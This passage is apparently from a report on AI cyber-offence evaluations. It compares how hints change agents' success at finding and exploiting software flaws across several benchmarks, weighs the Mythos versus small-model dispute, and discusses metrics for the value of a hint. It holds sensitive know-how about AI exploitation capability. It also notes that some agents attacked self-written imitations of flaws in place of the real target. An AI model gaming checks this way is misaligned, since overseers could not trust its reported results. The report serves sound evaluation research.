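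The Level 1 descriptions may still be better than the ones attackers usually get. GPT-4.1 wrote them from the developers' notes on the repair, and Wang and colleagues dropped flaws whose notes lacked enough information, such as the approximate location and cause. The Level 1 score may therefore somewhat overstate how well an agent would do with an ordinary public report.

The results also differ for flaws published after GPT-4.1's training data ends. Of 142 such flaws, GPT-4.1 reproduced 5 at Level 0 (3.5%, the same rate as for the whole set) and 8 at Level 1 (5.6%, compared with 9.7% for older flaws). A description might work partly by helping the model recall flaws from its training data. But eight successes are too few to establish this, and Wang and colleagues found no statistically significant difference between old and new flaws.

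The best Level 1 result in the paper was 22.0%, from GPT-5 on a sample of 300 flaws. All these scores are from 2025, so that result does not measure what current models can do.

### Finding a different flaw

At Level 0, the agent can find any flaw in the program but gets credit for only one particular flaw. If a program had ten flaws and an agent found one of them at random on every attempt, it would score 10% on average.

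Wang and colleagues found 759 cases in which an agent's proof of concept also crashed the repaired version, so either the agent had triggered a different flaw from the intended one or the repair was incomplete. Thirty-five of these also crashed the latest version of the software, and the researchers traced them to nine previously unknown flaws. They then ran agents on the current versions of 431 projects without giving them a target. GPT-4.1 found 7 unknown flaws and GPT-5 found 22, with 4 in common. These counts can't be converted into success rates because nobody knows how many flaws the projects contain.

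*CyberGym-E2E* (Shi, Rheem and colleagues, 2026) measured the size of the undercount. Agents start with the code and must find a flaw, trigger it and repair it without breaking the program's other functions. The evaluation separately records whether the agent repaired any flaw and whether it repaired the reference flaw, the one in the benchmark's records. In an easier version, the agent receives the proof of concept and the crash log and only has to write the repair. The table gives success rates on 920 flaws.

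| Agent | Repair only, with proof of concept | From code alone, any flaw | From code alone, reference flaw |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 87.1% | 65.9% | 22.2% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 83.0% | 43.8% | 20.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 84.1% | 37.9% | 15.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.6, no spending limit | 85.8% | 62.6% | 26.2% |

Counting only the reference flaw, instead of any flaw, would understate GPT-5.4's success by a factor of three and Gemini's by a factor of two. It would also shrink GPT-5.4's lead over Gemini from 22 points to less than 2. The two agents also perform nearly equally when they start with the proof of concept.

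The last two rows show that an agent without hints may be limited by its budget as well as by missing information. The first three rows come from runs with a limit of $10 per task. Removing the limit raised Opus 4.6's score from 37.9% to 62.6% with no added information. A low score at Level 0 may therefore mean that the agent could not find a flaw, or only that it could not find one for $10.

There are two reasons to treat the any-flaw scores with some care. Shi and colleagues found that a small fraction of the repairs suppressed the crash without fixing the defect. They also state that agents working from code alone get no information about the flaw, but their account of a typical successful run begins with the agent reading the vulnerability description. If some agents had descriptions, the discovery scores are too high.

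### From a category to a full report

Companies that run bug bounty programmes pay outsiders to report flaws. These reports make convenient hints because agents can be given only parts of them. *BountyBench* (Zhang, Ji and colleagues, 2025) used 40 flaws that had earned their finders between $10 and $30,485. Agents received either no information, the general category of the weakness, the category and the report's title, or the whole report. A title can reveal both which feature to examine and what is wrong with it. For example, one stated that users could delete any organisation's projects.

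The eight agents, each allowed up to three attempts, succeeded on 0% to 12.5% of the flaws when given no information (the paper's Detect task) and on 32.5% to 67.5% when given the whole report (the Exploit task). Even the vaguest hint, the category of weakness, raised the total value of the bounties that agents earned on Detect tasks from $9,700 to $18,705.

Different agents did best with and without the report. A custom agent using Claude 3.7 Sonnet exploited 67.5% of the flaws with the report and detected 5% without it, whereas OpenAI's Codex tool with the o3 model exploited 47.5% and detected 12.5%. Codex's lead in detection could easily be luck, since it found five of the 40 flaws and the Claude agent found two. A custom agent using GPT-4.1 exploited 55% but detected none.

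The report accounts for only part of the gap between Detect and Exploit. In the Exploit task, agents also received the program that would check their exploit, so they knew exactly what would count as success. They were also given any other information they needed to write the exploit, such as the identifier of the record to attack. To measure the value of the report alone, an evaluator would have to provide these extras in both tasks.

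Zhang and colleagues conclude that how much information a test should give agents depends on how capable the agents are. Most of their agents tied at the lowest score when given little information, so giving them more was necessary to distinguish them. As agents improve, they will start to tie at the highest score when fully informed, and the versions with less information will become more useful for comparing them.

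### The place and the exploit

A description usually reveals both where a flaw is and what kind of flaw it is. *AGENTCYBERRANGE* (Liu, Dai and colleagues, 2026) provides these two pieces of information separately. Its web tasks use 15 real applications containing 110 flaws. At Level 0 the agent gets only the application's address, at Level 1 it also learns which pages are vulnerable, and at Level 2 it also learns the type of flaw on each page. The difference in performance between Level 0 and Level 1 therefore measures how much knowing the location helps the agent.

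Cyber agents depend heavily on being told where the vulnerability is. Naming the vulnerable pages raised success by as much as 21.8 percentage points, while naming the type of flaw helped less and less consistently. GPT-5.5 found 35% of the flaws two interactions away from the starting page, but only 11% of those six away. Liu and colleagues conclude that agents fail mainly because they do not explore far enough to reach the vulnerable page.

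That conclusion holds only partly for GPT-5.5, the strongest of the six systems. Its success rate was 16.1% without hints, about half the 33.0% it reached with them, and it failed on two-thirds of the flaws even with hints. Exploitation therefore seems to be at least as large an obstacle as exploration. However, each run allowed 150 steps for a whole application, and some applications contained more than a dozen flaws, so an agent given a list of vulnerable pages might have run out of steps before reaching the end.

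Repeated attempts raised the score nearly as much as the hints did. The unhinted score of 16.1% is an average over three attempts, and it rises to 28.2% if a flaw counts as found when any of the three attempts found it. An attacker who can run the agent repeatedly therefore needs less information.

The second half of the benchmark tests post-exploitation, which is what an attacker does after getting into a network. The agents had to spread through eight simulated company networks with 156 machines in total. A map of the network, given at Level 1, had limited benefit for several agents. The more specific hints at Level 2, about known flaws and where to find leaked passwords, raised GPT-5.5's score from 31.7% to 46.3%. The difference from the web tasks makes sense, because the location of the flaw is most of what an agent exploring a website is looking for. But a list of machines does not show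 which ones can be broken into or in what order, and agents wasted many steps on machines with no weakness.

### Starting with the patch, or with only a name

Some evaluations tell agents where the vulnerability is in order to study what they can do with it. In *EXPLOITBENCH*, Lee and Brumley (2026) gave agents the identifier, a short description and the patch for each of 41 flaws in V8, the part of the Chrome browser that runs JavaScript. They withheld only the proof of concept. They graded progress in 16 steps, from running the lines of code that the patch changes to making the program execute instructions chosen by the attacker.

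When given the patch, all nine models reached the repaired code on at least 38 of the 41 flaws, which requires only reading the patch. The eight publicly available models triggered between 5 and 27 of the flaws. None of them reached the final step in the main comparison, although GPT-5.5 did so once when it ran in OpenAI's own command-line tool. Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, which was not public, reached the final step on 18. As with the picture puzzles that Hong and colleagues used, the models still performed differently when given the hint.

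Lee and Brumley also ran the agents with occasional reminders to submit their work, or to continue when they stopped early. These prompts contained no information about the flaw. With them, the number of flaws on which GPT-5.5 gained some control over the engine's memory rose from 13 to 22, while for Gemini 3.1 Pro it fell from 16 to 8, partly because more of its runs ended in technical failures. An evaluator who adds a hint and a prompt of this kind at the same time may attribute the prompt's effect to the hint.

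At the other extreme, *ReproBench* (He, Wu and colleagues, 2026) gave agents only a CVE identifier. The 30 flaws were in firmware, the software built into devices such as routers. The agent had to find out what the flaw was, obtain the right version of the firmware, get it running without the device and then trigger the flaw. Five models had three attempts at each flaw. Counting the best attempt, they succeeded in 8 of 150 model-flaw pairs, or 5.3%.

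In one way, this test gives agents the most information, because they could look up anything published about the flaw. He et al. chose flaws with plenty of public material, including proofs of concept. Rohlf's account of the GPT-4 study implies that this should have made the task easy, but the task was still hard because nobody had set up the target. The other benchmarks provide software that is already installed and running. The evaluator contributes this preparation too, though few people would call it a hint.

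The successes support this reading. Of the 16 runs that triggered a real flaw, 6 involved firmware written for the same type of processor as the test machine, so the agents did not need to emulate a different one. In 45.3% of the runs, agents could not get the firmware running and instead attacked a program they had written to imitate the flaw. A scorer that looked only for a working attack might have passed many of these runs.

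### Matching the information to the attacker

A public patch shows attackers where the vulnerability is, so the score agents get with that hint is the relevant one until users install the patch. The risk in that period depends on how quickly an agent can turn the patch into an exploit.

*Measuring LLMs' impact on N-day exploits* (Xiao, Abbott and colleagues, 2026) describes an evaluation at Anthropic that simulates this period. For 21 Windows flaws, the researchers gave models what an attacker would have on the day of the patch, namely the programs before and after the repair, Microsoft's public notice and the output of freely available analysis tools. The models had no network access, and the flaws were newer than their training data, so neither a web search nor memory could supply an exploit. Claude Mythos Preview triggered 18 of the flaws and turned 8 into complete exploits.

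For each of 18 flaws in Firefox's JavaScript engine, the models received the source code change that fixed it but not the test that developers had written to check the fix. An attacker reading the public code might also have had that test, so the evaluation may understate the risk in this respect. Mythos Preview built 8 working exploits, the first in just under an hour. Users typically received a fix 19 days after it appeared in Firefox's public code.

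These numbers measure one stage of an attack. The Firefox exploits worked against the JavaScript engine running on its own, not the full browser. A real attacker must also find targets, deliver the exploit and avoid detection.

A test of whether agents can find unpublished flaws should credit any real flaw, as CyberGym-E2E does, because an attacker has no reason to care which flaw the benchmark was built around. The budget should also match the attacker's, since a government would spend more than the $10 per program at which a criminal group might stop.

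Other attackers fall between these two cases because they have partial information. An employee who knows the layout of the company network is in roughly the same position as an agent at AgentCyberRange's Level 1. An amateur who has read about a flaw in the news and owns no test equipment is closer to the ReproBench setting, so the 5.3% figure is more relevant to that person than ExploitBench's results, which assume a well-prepared laboratory. An expert working with an agent is harder to place, because the expert may notice that one part of a program looks fragile and direct the agent there, giving it a hint that no public source contains. A low score without hints is therefore weak evidence that a model is safe when an expert uses it.

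The defences needed also depend on the two scores. If an agent does well with the patch but badly without it, most of the added danger comes after a flaw becomes public, and installing patches faster removes much of it. If the agent also does well from code alone, faster patching is not enough, because some of the flaws it finds will have no patch.

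## Did small models find the same vulnerabilities as Claude Mythos?

On 7 April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview and limited access to selected companies and open-source developers, because the model was unusually good at finding and exploiting software flaws. Within two days AISLE, a security company, replied that small, cheap models could detect the same flaws. The tests were different, though, because Mythos had to search for the flaws, whereas AISLE showed its models a piece of code that it already knew was flawed.

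### What Anthropic reported

*Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) describes the search. The researchers put a program and its source code in a container with no internet access and asked Claude, in a one-paragraph prompt, to find a vulnerability. To save effort, Claude first ranked the program's files from 1 to 5 by how likely they were to contain interesting flaws. Separate agents then took one file each, starting with the most promising. They could read the code, run the program and test their guesses. A final agent reviewed the reports and filtered out minor problems.

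Most of the dispute concerns two of the results, one in FreeBSD and one in OpenBSD, which are both free operating systems. After several hours of scanning hundreds of files, Mythos found a 17-year-old flaw in FreeBSD that lets an outsider take control of a file server, and it wrote a working exploit. The flaw is a missing length check, which is a common mistake. In OpenBSD, Mythos found a 27-year-old flaw that lets an outsider crash the machine. This flaw is much subtler because it depends on several conditions that look harmless on their own.

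The search that found the OpenBSD flaw took about a thousand runs, cost under $20,000, and produced several dozen other findings. The run that found the flaw cost under $50, but Carlini and colleagues warn that this price "only makes sense with full hindsight", since nobody could have known in advance which run would succeed.

Neither flaw was public, so Mythos could not have remembered either one, and nobody could have told it where to look. A later replication cannot offer the same assurance, because its designers already know where the flaws are. However, more than 99% of the vulnerabilities Anthropic said it had found were still unpatched and therefore secret, so outsiders could inspect only a few.

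### AISLE's test

In *AI Cybersecurity After Mythos*, AISLE's founder Stanislav Fort argued that the advantage in this field lies in the system around the model rather than in the model. AISLE sells an AI system that finds and repairs vulnerabilities, so it would profit if customers believed this, much as Anthropic profits if they believe its model is exceptional. But Fort published full transcripts, so readers can check the prompts.

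For the FreeBSD test, Fort isolated the function that contains the flaw and added some context, including that the function handles credentials from the network and that a certain length comes from the incoming message. He asked eight models to assess the function for vulnerabilities, each in a single call without tools. All eight flagged the flaw, including the smallest, which uses only 3.6 billion parameters (the numbers a model learns in training) at a time.

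The OpenBSD results were mixed. GPT-OSS-120b, an open model from OpenAI, recovered the whole flaw, and Fort gave it an A+. Kimi K2 recovered part of it and got an A−. The other six models got grades from B+ to F, and the one that got the F described the code as robust.

These models were also told more than the flaw's location. The flaw depends on what happens when the numbers that order network data pass their maximum and wrap around, like a car's odometer. *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overstated*, a review by a writer with a background in penetration testing, points out that the models were prompted to consider this wraparound. In follow-up questions about exploiting the FreeBSD flaw, Fort also told the models which of the system's defences did not apply, then credited them with recognising those facts.

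Fort acknowledged that the tests do not show open models finding and exploiting the FreeBSD flaw on their own, and called the results an upper bound on what these models would achieve in a fully autonomous scan. That bound may be slightly too low, because a model that could run code and retry might do better on the hard function. Much of the coverage left out these limits. The Decoder's headline was *The myth of Claude Mythos crumbles*.

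### The repaired function

After Fort's post appeared, a reader named Chase Brower gave one of the small models the repaired version of the FreeBSD function. The model still reported a vulnerability. Fort called this a very fair test and ran both versions through his models, three times each.

| Model | Flagged the flawed version | Flagged the repaired version |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-120b | 3 of 3 | 0 of 3 |
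| Qwen3 32B | 3 of 3 | 1 of 3 |
| Codestral 2508 | 3 of 3 | 2 of 3 |
| GPT-OSS-20b | 3 of 3 | 3 of 3 |
| Kimi K2 | 3 of 3 | 3 of 3 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 3 of 3 | 3 of 3 |
| Total | 18 of 18 | 12 of 18 |

The two versions differ only in the repair. If a model answers "vulnerable" to both, its answer does not depend on whether the flaw is there, so it is not evidence of the flaw. A null agent that printed "vulnerable" every time would also have got a perfect score in Fort's first FreeBSD test.

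How much a flag should change our minds depends on a ratio:

strength of evidence = P(flag if flawed) ÷ P(flag if sound).

The ratio for Kimi K2 is 1 ÷ 1 = 1, so a flag from it doesn't change the odds that the code is flawed. The ratio for the six models together is 1 ÷ 0.67, or 1.5. Suppose a program has 1,000 functions and one is flawed. A detector with the six models' combined rates would flag the flawed function and about 666 others, so a person would still have to check two-thirds of the program.

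Ordinary code might produce fewer false alarms than repaired code, since a repaired function looks almost the same as a flawed one. GPT-OSS-120b told the flawed and repaired versions apart, but three runs is a small sample. A model that raised a false alarm half the time would have a one-in-eight chance of raising none in three runs.

The models also explained their verdicts. On the flawed function, they correctly described the missing check, which is better evidence than the word "vulnerable" alone. But on the repaired function, they made up incorrect arguments for why the new check could fail. A reader who saw only one version of the function would have had trouble telling a sound explanation from an invented one.

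*A Function-Level Vulnerability Score Measures Flag Rate More Than the Model* (Cichoń and Dmitruk, 2026) reports this kind of control for 68 models, using 1,000 pairs of functions from before and after a repair. It subtracts the number of pairs a model got backwards (clearing the flawed version and flagging the repaired one) from the number it got right. A model that flags each function at random with probability p gets a pair right with probability p(1 − p) and backwards with the same probability, so the expected difference is zero for any p. For 37 of the 68 models, the difference was statistically indistinguishable from zero.

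The usual measure, F1, hides this. It combines missed flaws and false alarms, and a program that flags everything scores 0.67. The seven best-known models in the study scored between 0.52 and 0.67. Some of them did respond to the repairs. Grok 4.3, for instance, got 25% of pairs right and 4% backwards. But success on flawed functions alone, as in AISLE's first test, is weak evidence that a model can respond to repairs.

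### Whole files and single functions

*Needles and haystacks* (2026), by the security company Semgrep, tested how much it helps to isolate the flawed function. It gave five models either that function alone or the whole file containing it, with eight runs per model in each condition. The models, most of which were not small, were Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4, Gemini 3.1 Pro, and the open models DeepSeek R1 and Qwen 3.6-plus.

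When given the whole FreeBSD file, only 2 of 40 runs, both by GPT-5.4, reported the right function as their main finding. Opus mentioned it in seven of its eight runs, but only after reporting something else. When given the function alone, Opus, GPT-5.4 and Gemini each identified the general problem in all eight runs, and Qwen did so in seven. DeepSeek did much worse, though Semgrep's text and table differ on by how much. No run earned the top grade, which required stating how far the data could overrun its space.

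Semgrep divided the OpenBSD flaw into three parts. Given the whole file, no model found all three in any run, and only Qwen found two, in one run. Given only the function, every model except Gemini found at least one part in every run, and usually two. Models found all three parts in 4 of 40 runs, but in one of these DeepSeek then concluded that the code was safe.

The part the other runs missed appears to be the wraparound, which AISLE's prompt had told its models to consider. Semgrep used different models, so the comparison is imperfect, but it suggests that the sentence about wraparound gave away the hardest part.

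Later accounts simplify these results. *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overstated* states that the models "still mostly failed" when they had the function. They did mostly fail to describe the OpenBSD flaw completely, but the claim is not true of the FreeBSD flaw. Semgrep's own summary also overstates the results when it says that no model found the flaws without "extremely revealing hints", because four of the five models saw what was wrong when given the isolated FreeBSD function.

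Semgrep did not test repaired versions, so its successes with single functions are as doubtful as AISLE's. Its failures with whole files are also weaker evidence than they look, because a model with a 5% chance of finding a flaw in each run would miss it in all eight runs about two-thirds of the time. Anthropic made a thousand runs.

### The scaffold changes the result

Other replications gave the models a whole file and got very different results. Vidoc Security's *We Reproduced Anthropic's Mythos Findings With Public Models* used Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 in an open-source coding agent. Both models found the FreeBSD flaw in all three runs. Opus also found the OpenBSD flaw in all three runs, while GPT-5.4 never did. Both found a flaw in the cryptography library Botan, but only came close to finding the flaws in two other programs.

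Opus 4.6 missed the OpenBSD flaw in all eight of Semgrep's whole-file runs, so the difference is probably due to the scaffold. Vidoc Security's software first asked the model to divide the file into chunks, then sent a separate agent to each chunk. One published prompt assigns chunk 30 of 42 in the FreeBSD file and includes the flawed function's name and line numbers. Vidoc explains that the model's own planning step produced the line numbers, although the prompt looks like a hint from someone who knew the answer. Vidoc did choose the file, and it sells a product for finding flaws. Its report does not include the number of false alarms from the other 41 chunks.

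*Benchmarking Mythos-Linked Bug Rediscovery* (David and Gervais, 2026) ran a more controlled test and got worse results. It gave three models the right file for each of six flaws linked to Mythos, and each model had three attempts per flaw. The models found the intended flaw in 6 of 54 attempts. Four of these successes were on the FreeBSD flaw, and none were on the OpenBSD flaw. Kimi K2, which had flagged the FreeBSD flaw every time in AISLE's test, found none of the six and reported 21 other suspected flaws instead.

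David and Gervais call one of the three models Claude Opus 4.7, but the identifier they list contains the date May 2025 and appears to belong to the much older Opus 4. They also had no repaired files to compare with, which they list as a limitation.

AISLE then tried scanning without hand-picked functions. In *System Over Model*, Fort describes a scanner that has a cheap model write a briefing on each file, search the file for flaws, and review the suspected flaws over several rounds. Fort ran it with six models on the flawed and repaired versions of the FreeBSD file. The models found the flaw in 13 of 18 runs on the flawed version and falsely reported it in one of 18 runs on the repaired version.

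Three of these models had also taken the earlier test, which allows a rough comparison. Given the isolated function, they flagged the flaw in nine of nine runs and the repaired version in four of nine. Given the scanner and the whole file, they flagged the flaw in six of nine runs and the repaired version in one of nine. The scaffold made the models miss the flaw more often, but it also made their reports better evidence that the flaw was present. The test on the repaired file counted only reports about this one flaw, so the true number of false alarms may be higher.

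Fort next ran the scanner on the whole FreeBSD kernel, the core of the operating system, with about 35,000 files. Hundreds of suspected flaws remained after the automatic review. Fort's team examined the top 30 to 40 with coding assistants and found several real bugs, one of which FreeBSD's maintainer confirmed. All of AISLE's scans and tests that weekend cost under $100 in model fees. This is evidence that a small model can help find unknown flaws without being told where to look. But Fort does not report that the scan found the Mythos flaw and ranked it high enough for a person to examine. He infers from the tests on the single file that it would have.

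An independent test shows why that step is uncertain. In *System Over Model, Tested*, the blogger clearbluejar ran AISLE's scanner on about 50 FreeBSD files with two open models. Neither scan included the flaw in its final results. One model dropped it after wrongly concluding that a length check was present. The other found it, but the review rounds did not agree. In further runs on only the file containing the flaw, the first model found it in all 17 attempts, and the second model's finding survived review in 11 of 14.

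So the models could usually find the flaw, but the false alarms remained. The first model's scan had produced 30 findings that passed review. clearbluejar read all of them and found one real defect, which was not the Mythos flaw. An extra stage that checked whether an attacker could reach the code cut the 30 findings to five. It also kept the Mythos flaw when clearbluejar fed it in separately.

### The empty cells

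The table below applies the comparison from the start of the report to the results for the two flaws, with each flaw's location as the hint. The tests graded answers differently, so the counts are only a rough measure of how the models did.

| Flaw and model | Given the function or file | Given the whole codebase |
|---|---|---|
| FreeBSD, Mythos Preview | Empty | Found |
| FreeBSD, other models | Function: Fort, 8 of 8 models; Semgrep, 31 of 32 runs without DeepSeek. File: Fort's scanner, 13 of 18 runs; Vidoc Security, 6 of 6; David and Gervais, 4 of 9; Semgrep, 2 of 40 | Empty (AISLE's scan found other flaws) |
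| OpenBSD, Mythos Preview | Empty | Found in a search of about 1,000 runs |
| OpenBSD, other models | Function: Fort, 1 of 8 models in full; Semgrep, 3 of 40 runs in full. File: Vidoc Security, 3 of 6; David and Gervais, 0 of 9; Semgrep, 0 of 40 | Empty |

Clearbluejar's scans of 50 files fall between the two columns. The claim that small models matched Mythos rests on comparing the lower-left cell with the upper-right cell. Neither flaw has two filled cells in the same column.

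The table also doesn't include a Mythos result on repaired code. The nearest outside evidence comes from curl, a widely used program for transferring data. Its maintainer, Daniel Stenberg, reports in *Mythos finds a curl vulnerability* (2026) that Mythos listed five vulnerabilities as confirmed. His team judged one to be a real but minor vulnerability, three to be false alarms and one an ordinary bug. Mythos therefore raises false alarms too, although Cloudflare, which also used it, found it clearly better than other models in this respect.

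Carlini and colleagues did compare models under equal conditions in a different test. Mythos Preview and two earlier Claude models each made one attempt at about 7,000 entry points in open-source programs. Mythos caused 595 crashes in the two mildest categories, two to four times as many as Opus 4.6, depending on how one reads the counts. Mythos achieved full control of the program, the most severe category, ten times, while Opus never did. These results suggest that Mythos is moderately better at finding flaws and much better at exploiting them, but the earlier models were not small, and Anthropic ran the test itself.

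Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) reached a similar judgement from the wider public evidence. It found a clear advance in writing exploits, but could not establish how much better Mythos was at finding flaws for a given budget, because companies began spending far more on looking for them when Mythos arrived.

### When the scaffold supplies the hint

Fort's best reply to his critics is that a good scaffold narrows the search. A working system selects pieces of code, works out where their input comes from and asks a model about each piece, so the model doesn't have to read an entire operating system at once. Anthropic's scaffold also ranked the files and gave each agent one of them. On this view, AISLE's first test simply started from the point a scaffold would have reached.

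There is good evidence that scaffolds can make this contribution. *Antaeus* (2026) tested the same models on 35 known flaws with and without a scaffold that gathers relevant context from the rest of the program. With it, Opus 4.7 found 20 flaws and GPT-5.4 found 14, while the best result without it was 13. Both the scaffold and the choice of model therefore affected the results. *Code-Augur* (2026) used a different scaffold with an open model and, for $1.39, found a flaw in wolfSSL, another cryptography library, that Mythos had reported first.

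But a scaffold that selects the flawed function also selects thousands of sound ones, and the model has to judge those too. AISLE's first test left out the sound functions. When Fort added one, most of the models misjudged it.

Context counts as the system's own work if the system could have produced it without anyone knowing the answer. A practical check is whether the same software, with the same settings, could run on code whose flaws nobody has found. The evaluator must then count everything the software reports, including false alarms. Otherwise a scaffold could appear to narrow the search by sending every function to the model and letting the evaluator pick out the right answer afterwards.

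By this standard, Anthropic's file ranking counts as part of the system, since nobody knew where the flaws were. The line numbers in Vidoc's prompts also count as part of the system, though Vidoc chose the file. In AISLE's first test, an evaluator who had read Anthropic's account chose the function and supplied the advice about wraparound.

AISLE's scanner is a harder case. Its briefings come from the model, but its standard prompt includes worked examples of flaws. The newsletter tl;dr sec, in *Dissecting Mythos*, quotes Sean Heelan, whose agents wrote the QuickJS exploits described earlier. Heelan points out that one of these examples shows the same kind of mistake as the FreeBSD flaw. The mistake is so common that a designer might well have chosen it without thinking of FreeBSD, but the example still makes the test on the FreeBSD file easier. AISLE could measure how much easier by replacing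 it with an example of an unrelated flaw and rerunning the test. The objection applies less to the new bugs from the kernel scan, because nobody knew about them when AISLE wrote the prompt.

The same question applies to the stage that clearbluejar added after reading the first model's false alarms. Because the stage was a response to those false alarms, its success on them is weak evidence of how it would do elsewhere. The stage also cut the second model's findings from 21 to four, which is better evidence, but those findings came from the same 50 files.

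To fill the empty cells, an evaluator would run Mythos and a small model with the same scaffold and budget on the full FreeBSD and OpenBSD codebases, both before and after the flaws were patched. This becomes harder with each new model because the two flaws are now well known, and a model trained after April 2026 may have memorized where they are.

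## How can the value of a hint be measured?

Much of the argument about Mythos concerned how much a model gains from being shown the right function. An evaluator can express such a gain as a change in success rate, the extra attempts the agent needs without the hint, bits of information, or human time saved. Which agent a hint helps more, and by how much, can depend on the measure.

The two invented agents from the start of the report can serve as an example. If all their tasks are equally hard, an agent that succeeds with probability p needs 1/p attempts on average to succeed once.

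| Measure | Stronger agent (20% to 60%) | Weaker agent (1% to 55%) |
|---|---|---|
| Change in success rate | 40 points | 54 points |
| Average attempts without and with the hint | 5 and 1.7 | 100 and 1.8 |
| Bits | 1.6 | 5.8 |

Each bit means half as many attempts. The hint cuts the stronger agent's attempts by a factor of 3, or about 1.6 bits (log₂ 3), and the weaker agent's by a factor of 55, or 5.8 bits. The hint therefore helps the weaker agent about a third more when measured in percentage points, but eighteen times more when measured by the factor by which attempts fall.

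For someone who gets only one try, a hint's value is best measured by the percentage points it adds to the chance of success. An attacker with a private copy of the software can retry as often as the budget allows, so a hint that raises the success rate per attempt from 1% to 2% halves the expected cost of succeeding.

Average scores can mislead about the number of attempts an agent needs. An agent that always solves 20 of 100 tasks and never solves the other 80 scores 20%, but it gains nothing by retrying, so the evaluator has to estimate attempts task by task. Often, an agent never succeeds without the hint. No successes in 100 attempts is compatible with a true success rate of up to about 3%. If the agent then succeeds 55% of the time with the hint, the evaluator can say only that the hint is worth at least 4.2 bits.

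One easily understood measure of a hint's value is the human time it saves. If an analyst needs six hours to find a flaw and two more to exploit it, a description of the flaw saves about six hours. But nobody can come to the same task fresh twice, so the evaluator needs two comparable groups of skilled people, one with the hint and one without. Human time saved may also poorly reflect how much the hint helps an agent. Reading 390,000 lines of code would take a person weeks and an agent much less, so being told where to look may save the person far more time.

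### Hints that save thinking

A hint may leave the success rate unchanged and still let the agent finish sooner. Pass (2026), in *The Value of a Prompt*, defines a measure that counts both effects. Models read and write text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. In simplified form, the cost of an answer is

cost = tokens used per attempt ÷ probability of the right answer,

and the value of a hint in bits is log₂(cost without the hint ÷ cost with it).

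Suppose a model without the hint thinks for 8,000 tokens and is right half the time, so it uses an average of 16,000 tokens per correct answer. With the hint, it thinks for 1,000 tokens and is still right half the time, so it uses an average of 2,000. The hint is worth log₂(16,000/2,000) = 3 bits, even though the success rate is the same.

A model's thinking differs from run to run, so Pass samples many runs, finds the stopping point in each that uses the fewest resources, and takes the median of that amount across runs. The mean would be sensitive to the rare run that happens to find the decisive idea.

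Pass tried the measure on twelve school mathematics problems with a small open model, using the first step of a correct solution as the hint. For six problems, the hint had positive value throughout the range of runs examined. In five of these, it made the right answer less likely if the model had to answer at once, and helped only by reducing the thinking the model needed to reach a good answer. For the other six problems, the hint's effect was harmful, negligible or mixed, so a correct hint is not necessarily useful. The test illustrates the measure, but twelve problems and one small model are too few to estimate how often correct hints fail to help.

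The measured value of a hint also depends on what counts as the answer. Suppose the target is a proof followed by 20 random characters, each drawn from 64 symbols. A hint that lists those characters is worth about 120 bits but contains no mathematics. Where a checker exists, Pass suggests using its verdict as the target. For a cyber task, the target would then be any working proof of concept rather than one particular piece of code.

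Qin and Zhang (2026), in *Agentic System as Compressor*, apply similar accounting to whole agent systems, measuring how few bits a system needs to reconstruct a target. In small experiments with chess moves, protein sequences and other material, adding agent components such as retrieval reduced the number of bits needed.

### Subtracting an expert's help

Researchers have already used bits in safety evaluations. In 2024, Phuong and colleagues at Google DeepMind wanted to estimate how often agents would complete dangerous tasks at which they almost always failed. An agent with a 0.1% success rate needs about 1,000 runs to succeed once, so the researchers gave agents help and then tried to subtract its value.

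In one method, expert best-of-N, the model proposes N possible actions each time the agent has to act, and the software ranks them by how likely the model was to produce them. A human expert reads down the list and picks the first action that seems to make progress. Picking the i-th action counts as log₂(i(i + 1)) bits of help. This amounts to assuming that the agent, left alone, would have taken that action with probability 1/(i(i + 1)). These probabilities (1/2, 1/6, 1/12 and so on) add up to 1 over an endless list.

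Suppose the expert picks the first action, then the third, then the second. The estimated chance that the agent would have succeeded alone is

1/2 × 1/12 × 1/6 = 1/144.

In bits, the help cost 1 + 3.6 + 2.6, or about 7.2.

Now suppose that the agent's first choice is always good. The expert picks it ten times in a row and contributes nothing, but the method still counts 1 bit of help per step, so it estimates the agent's chance of unaided success as 1/1,024.

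*Analyzing Probabilistic Methods for Evaluating Agent Capabilities* (Højmark, Pimpale and colleagues, 2024) compared these estimates with success rates measured over 100 unaided runs on each of ten tasks. The estimates were too low on all ten and bore little relation to the true rates. One task only required the agent to submit 1 and then keep submitting double the previous number. The agent succeeded in 96% of unaided runs, but the estimate was 0.4%. The task has eight milestones, and eight first picks give 1/256, which is also 0.4%, so counting unnecessary help against the agent probably explains the whole error. The estimates came from only three assisted runs per task, and the researchers left out failed runs, which can only have raised the estimates.

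Rescaling the bits would not help. Højmark and colleagues imagine adding trivial steps to an easy task, such as printing "hello world" after fixing a bug. Each step adds a bit but barely changes the difficulty, so with enough of them the easy task has the same bit count as a hard one. Any formula that uses only the bit count would then predict the same success rate for both tasks, even though their actual rates differ.

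A better measure would reflect how likely the agent was to make progress without the hint. If 15 of 16 proposed actions would make progress, the step should count as about log₂(16/15), or 0.09 bits. Overcounting the information in a hint is dangerous because it makes an agent look less capable than it is.

### Starting the agent partway

The DeepMind researchers' other method divides a task into milestones that the agent must reach in order. The evaluator starts some runs at the beginning and others from a state in which the earlier milestones are already complete, then multiplies the success rates:

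P(task) = P(step 1) × P(step 2, given step 1) × P(step 3, given steps 1 and 2) × …

If each of four steps succeeds one time in five, the whole task succeeds one time in 625. A few dozen runs per step can measure the separate rates, whereas a few dozen runs of the whole task would probably all fail. Starting each step from a prepared state gives the agent a large hint, and multiplying the step rates together is meant to remove the hint's effect.

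Højmark and colleagues ran 100 attempts per milestone on the same ten tasks. When they counted an unaided run as successful only if it reached every milestone in order, as the method assumes, the true success rate fell outside the method's 97.5% interval on one of the ten tasks. It fell outside the interval on seven when they graded runs by the final answer alone, which is what an evaluator usually cares about.

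All seven misses were underestimates, because agents reached the right answer by routes that skipped or reordered the milestones. In a task about quantities of freon, the milestone estimate was 56% and the true rate was 91%. Two misses were narrow (76.0% against an upper limit of 75.3%, and 25.0% against 23.2%), and 100 runs are too few to measure the true rate that precisely, so five clear misses would be a more cautious count. However, the researchers had chosen tasks whose steps depend on each other, which favours the method. Debugging a large program, which can be started in many places, should produce larger errors.

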